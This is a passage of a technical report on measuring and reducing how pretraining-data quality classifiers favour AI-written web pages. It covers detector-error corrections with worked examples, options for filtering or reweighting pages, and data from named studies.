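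## How could a developer measure or reduce the effect?

A developer with a recent crawl already has the pages, quality scores and threshold, which are most of what the missing measurement requires. The difficult part is estimating which pages a language model wrote, because the detector's errors can look like a preference of the quality classifier. Ways to reduce the effect are harder to judge because researchers have tested most of them only on related problems.

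### An audit on one snapshot

The audit should start with a single 2026 snapshot that has already been filtered heuristically and deduplicated, to isolate the classifier's effect. The developer draws a random sample of pages, scores every page with each classifier, and runs an AI detector on both the kept and rejected pages.

Visokay and colleagues analysed about 72,000 pages per snapshot. A filter that keeps 8% would leave fewer than 6,000, enough for an overall comparison but not for one broken down by subject, length and type of site. The developer should therefore sample high-scoring pages more heavily and weight the results to correct for this.

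The developer can test the share claim by comparing the AI-written share of the whole sample before and after filtering. To test the authorship claim, the developer can group pages with the same subject, similar length and the same type of site, then compare the pass rates of AI-written and human-written pages within each group. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) offers a precedent for matching by length, since it pairs human and chatbot texts of matched length to stop detectors from using length as a clue.

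Matching on format as well would narrow the question to whether a chatbot's tutorial passes more often than a person's. If chatbots write more tutorials than people do, matching on format would hide part of their advantage, so the developer should report results with and without it.

### When detector errors look like a preference

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors rely on stylistic cues specific to their training data rather than on stable signs of machine authorship. This strengthens the earlier concern that detectors will wrongly flag the polished human exposition that quality classifiers keep.

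Detectors' error rates vary between kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but on web pages from before 2022, their main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by site, which suggests that page templates caused some of them.

The standard form of the correction from the section on filtered corpora uses the detector's sensitivity (the fraction of AI-written pages it flags) and its specificity (the fraction of human pages it leaves unflagged):

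true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose language models wrote 20% of the pages and the classifier keeps those pages at the same rate as the others, so their share stays at 20%. The detector's sensitivity is 72%. Its specificity is 95.5% on the whole pool but 88% (an invented figure) on the kept pages, because they contain more formal exposition.

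| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| True AI-written share | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged share | 18% | 24% |
| Corrected, with the right specificity for each | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected, with 95.5% for both | 20% | 29% |

For the kept pages, the correct calculation is (0.24 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%. The uncorrected flags give a selection ratio of 1.4, although the true ratio is 1. Using the whole pool's specificity for the kept pages gives a ratio of 1.6, which is worse than not correcting.

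A developer can measure the detector's specificity on kept pages by putting a crawl snapshot from before 2022 through the same filter and running the detector on the pages that pass. If the detector flags 12% of them, its specificity on kept pages is 88%. Visokay and colleagues used a pre-2022 snapshot to get the specificity for their estimates of the whole crawl. They used a commercial detector, Pangram 4, to check that flags on such old pages are mistakes. Their open detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 early pages, while Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of them among the 1,593.

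An old snapshot doesn't show how human writing has changed since it was taken. If people have picked up chatbots' phrases, a detector will make more mistakes on today's human pages than on those from 2019. Visokay and colleagues allow for this by letting the error rates in their model change after the control period.

An old snapshot can't provide the detector's sensitivity either, and the sensitivity may also differ between kept and rejected pages. Detectors are weakest on short texts, for instance, so if the filter prefers longer pages, AI-written text will be easier to detect among the pages it keeps. If the sensitivity on kept pages in the example were really 80%, a developer who assumed 72% would estimate an AI-written share of 23% instead of 20%. One way to measure the sensitivity on kept pages is to generate articles like those that websites publish, put them through the filter, and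 count how many of the surviving articles the detector flags.

A developer could also use two different detectors and count only the pages that both flag. This would produce far fewer false positives but miss more AI-written text. The two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used both flagged only 0.3% of 1.77 million early English pages. Each caught about 72% of the machine-written texts in one benchmark, and the correlation between their misses implies that about 58% were caught by both.

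### Keeping AI-written pages out

Training only on snapshots from before ChatGPT's release would almost eliminate the effect, whatever kind of text the classifier scores highly. But the developer would lose everything published since then and would be short of text. Mohri and colleagues note that DCLM's filters reduce its pre-2023 pool to about 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens from all sources.

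A smaller change would be to keep the oldest copy of each page. When Ettinger and colleagues removed near-identical pages from Olmo 3's training data, they kept the most recent copy. If a site's owner had used a chatbot to lightly polish a page, this rule would keep the polished version and discard the original. Keeping the oldest copy would preserve the original, but also outdated prices and facts.

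A developer could instead remove the pages that a detector flags. In a set of 1,000 English pages, language models would have written about 330 at the share estimated for August 2026. With the error rates above, removing every page that the main detector flags would cut the AI-written share from 33% to 13% and lose 30 of the 670 human pages. Removing only pages that both detectors flag would cut the share to 17% and lose about two human pages. On bilingual sites, the first rule would discard more than a quarter of human writing.

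Detection also takes a lot of computation. In the study by Visokay and colleagues, the main detector processed about 30 pages a second. At that speed, one copy of their set-up would take about ten years to process the 9.7 billion pages in Olmo 3's deduplicated pool. Running the detector only on pages that pass the quality filter would avoid most of this computation.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeatedly fine-tuned two small models on mixtures of human text and text generated in earlier rounds. The higher a detector's estimate that a text was machine-generated, the less likely they were to sample it for training, but they did not delete suspect texts outright. Models trained on these weighted samples did not get worse over the rounds, while models trained on the whole mixture did.

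When human and machine text were equally common, weighted sampling beat a perfect detector that removed all the machine text. This suggests that some machine text is worth keeping, though the weighted sample was also larger than the human text alone, so extra training may explain part of the gain. The experiments used models with at most 360 million parameters and did not involve pretraining. On unfamiliar text, the detector's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks machine text above human text, fell from 0.986 to 0.943, so a developer would have to keep updating it as new chatbots appeared.

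A developer can filter text for variety without identifying who wrote it. *No Model Required* (2026) scores each text's complexity from the lengths of its repeated sequences. After six rounds of fine-tuning, models trained on the filtered text produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than models trained without the filter. Such a filter might remove the most repetitive chatbot text from a crawl, but it would keep varied chatbot text and could reject repetitive human pages.

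### Changing what the classifier learns

For a classifier like DCLM's, the obvious change is to remove chatbot answers from the positive examples. The Marin project's results with Stack Exchange and Wikipedia suggest that this need not reduce performance much. A more capable classifier might offset part of any loss. In *Fasttext vs BERT*, which used exam questions as positive examples, switching to BERT improved the trained model's predictions by about 0.015 bits per byte on one set of evaluation texts, a difference the team considered significant.

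Removing chatbot answers from the positive examples would stop the classifier from learning directly that machine wording is "high quality", but it could still score that style highly if the remaining human positives were fluent explanations and the negatives were mostly messy web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues had a similar problem with length, and solved it only when they matched the negatives as well as the positives. A developer could similarly add fluent, well-organised pages with little useful content to the negatives, including some written by chatbots. Nobody seems to have tested this.

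A more direct remedy is to train on pairs of pages that differ only in style and give both the same label. The 100,000 pages that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had rewritten would be a good start, after a check that each rewrite kept the facts. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a developer might not even need to retrain. Rewriting changes a page's embedding from x to x′, and so changes its score by w · (x′ − x). Let d be the average of x′ − x over many pairs, and replace the weights w with

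w′ = w − ((w · d) / (d · d)) d.

Then w′ · d = 0, so rewriting no longer changes the average score across those pairs, though individual pages' scores can still rise or fall. The main risk is that d also captures real differences in clarity, which would make the new classifier worse at recognising good explanations.

Researchers have tested related methods on preference models, which score chatbot answers during later tuning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding a stylistic fault, such as jargon or vagueness, to answers that people had rejected, then training the models to keep ranking those answers below the preferred ones. The training substantially reduced all five biases tested and left average benchmark scores almost unchanged.

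*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies the idea to tuning a language model on preferred and rejected answers. It uses pairs that state the same facts in different styles, and weights them to cancel the style preference in the other pairs. But a single weight cancels only the average preference and can leave biases within particular formats. A web classifier corrected this way might show no average bias while still overrating chatbot tutorials and underrating chatbot reviews.

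### Changing how developers use the scores

Setting a separate threshold for each page format would stop tutorials from displacing diaries or news reports, but tutorials written by chatbots could still displace those written by people. It would also keep more pages from formats with little useful material.

Setting a separate threshold for each subject could increase the share of AI-written text. In the invented pool from the first section, the filter favoured AI-written pages within both educational and commercial subjects, but the overall AI-written share fell from 25% to 17% because the filter rejected most commercial pages, where AI-written text was more common. If the developer kept the same fraction of each subject, with the same preference within each, the AI-written share would rise to 33%. A developer who wants less AI-written text should therefore measure its share by subject before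 setting separate thresholds.

Combining classifiers helps only if they overrate different pages. Taking the highest of several scores, as Nemotron-CC's developers did, favors pages that any one classifier overrates. Requiring the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to agree would remove pages that only one overrates, but they agreed on just a tenth of the pages that either rated highly in Su and colleagues' comparison. Requiring agreement also wouldn't remove a preference that both share, such as one for orderly explanation.

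A developer could also choose pages for diversity instead of quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* tests a method that favours pages whose embeddings differ most from those already chosen. The table compares models trained on 60 billion tokens of web text. The filters kept 40% of the pool. In the last column, lower is better.

| Selection method | Average accuracy on seven language tasks | Bits per byte on code |
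|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| Diversity | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |

Diversity sampling achieved about half of the classifier's gain on language tasks and did better on code. It would probably reject many near-identical chatbot articles on the same subject but might keep one on an unusual subject, so its effect on the share of AI-written text is uncertain.

### Filtering less

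Loosening the threshold lowers the highest selection ratio a classifier can produce. Mohri and colleagues found that the usual objection to doing so, that models learn less from unfiltered text, stops being true with enough computing power.

Researchers compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions. The full DCLM pipeline kept only 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so training repeated them many times. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. Large models could even benefit from extra documents with their words in random order, presumably because they still learned which words occur together.

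The researchers then varied the size of the pool up to 10 billion tokens and projected the results to DCLM's full 240 trillion. They estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. This estimate relies on extrapolating across a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. It also uses RefinedWeb as the filtered text, which was filtered with rules rather than a quality classifier, so it doesn't show when raw text would overtake DCLM's final corpus.

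Evidence from smaller training runs is less clear. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the threshold for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found no clear trend in the best threshold as computing power grew.

As a caveat, Mohri and colleagues say they expect the share of AI-written pages to grow and that it is unclear whether this will do harm. They also suggest that false text that looks just like good text could be harmful, because a model can't easily learn to treat it separately. They found little of it in a small check, where pages supporting the correct answers to exam questions outnumbered pages contradicting those answers by more than ten to one. Fluent but inaccurate chatbot articles would be text of this kind, so the result might not hold for a 2026 crawl.

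### What developers report using

Olmo 3 ranks pages by quality within each topic, which works like setting a separate threshold for each topic. Ettinger and colleagues split each topic into 20 quality levels, giving 480 groups whose shares they could control. They list no AI-text detector among their web-processing steps.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes something like a combination of classifiers, applied to crawls up to October 2025. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen models to assess pages on eight criteria, none of which is authorship. The coherence and grammar criteria probably favour chatbot prose, but those for factual accuracy and information density could count against a padded or mistaken article.

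DeepSeek emphasized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, which makes a corpus less dependent on ordinary web pages. The Beam team chose looser filtering.
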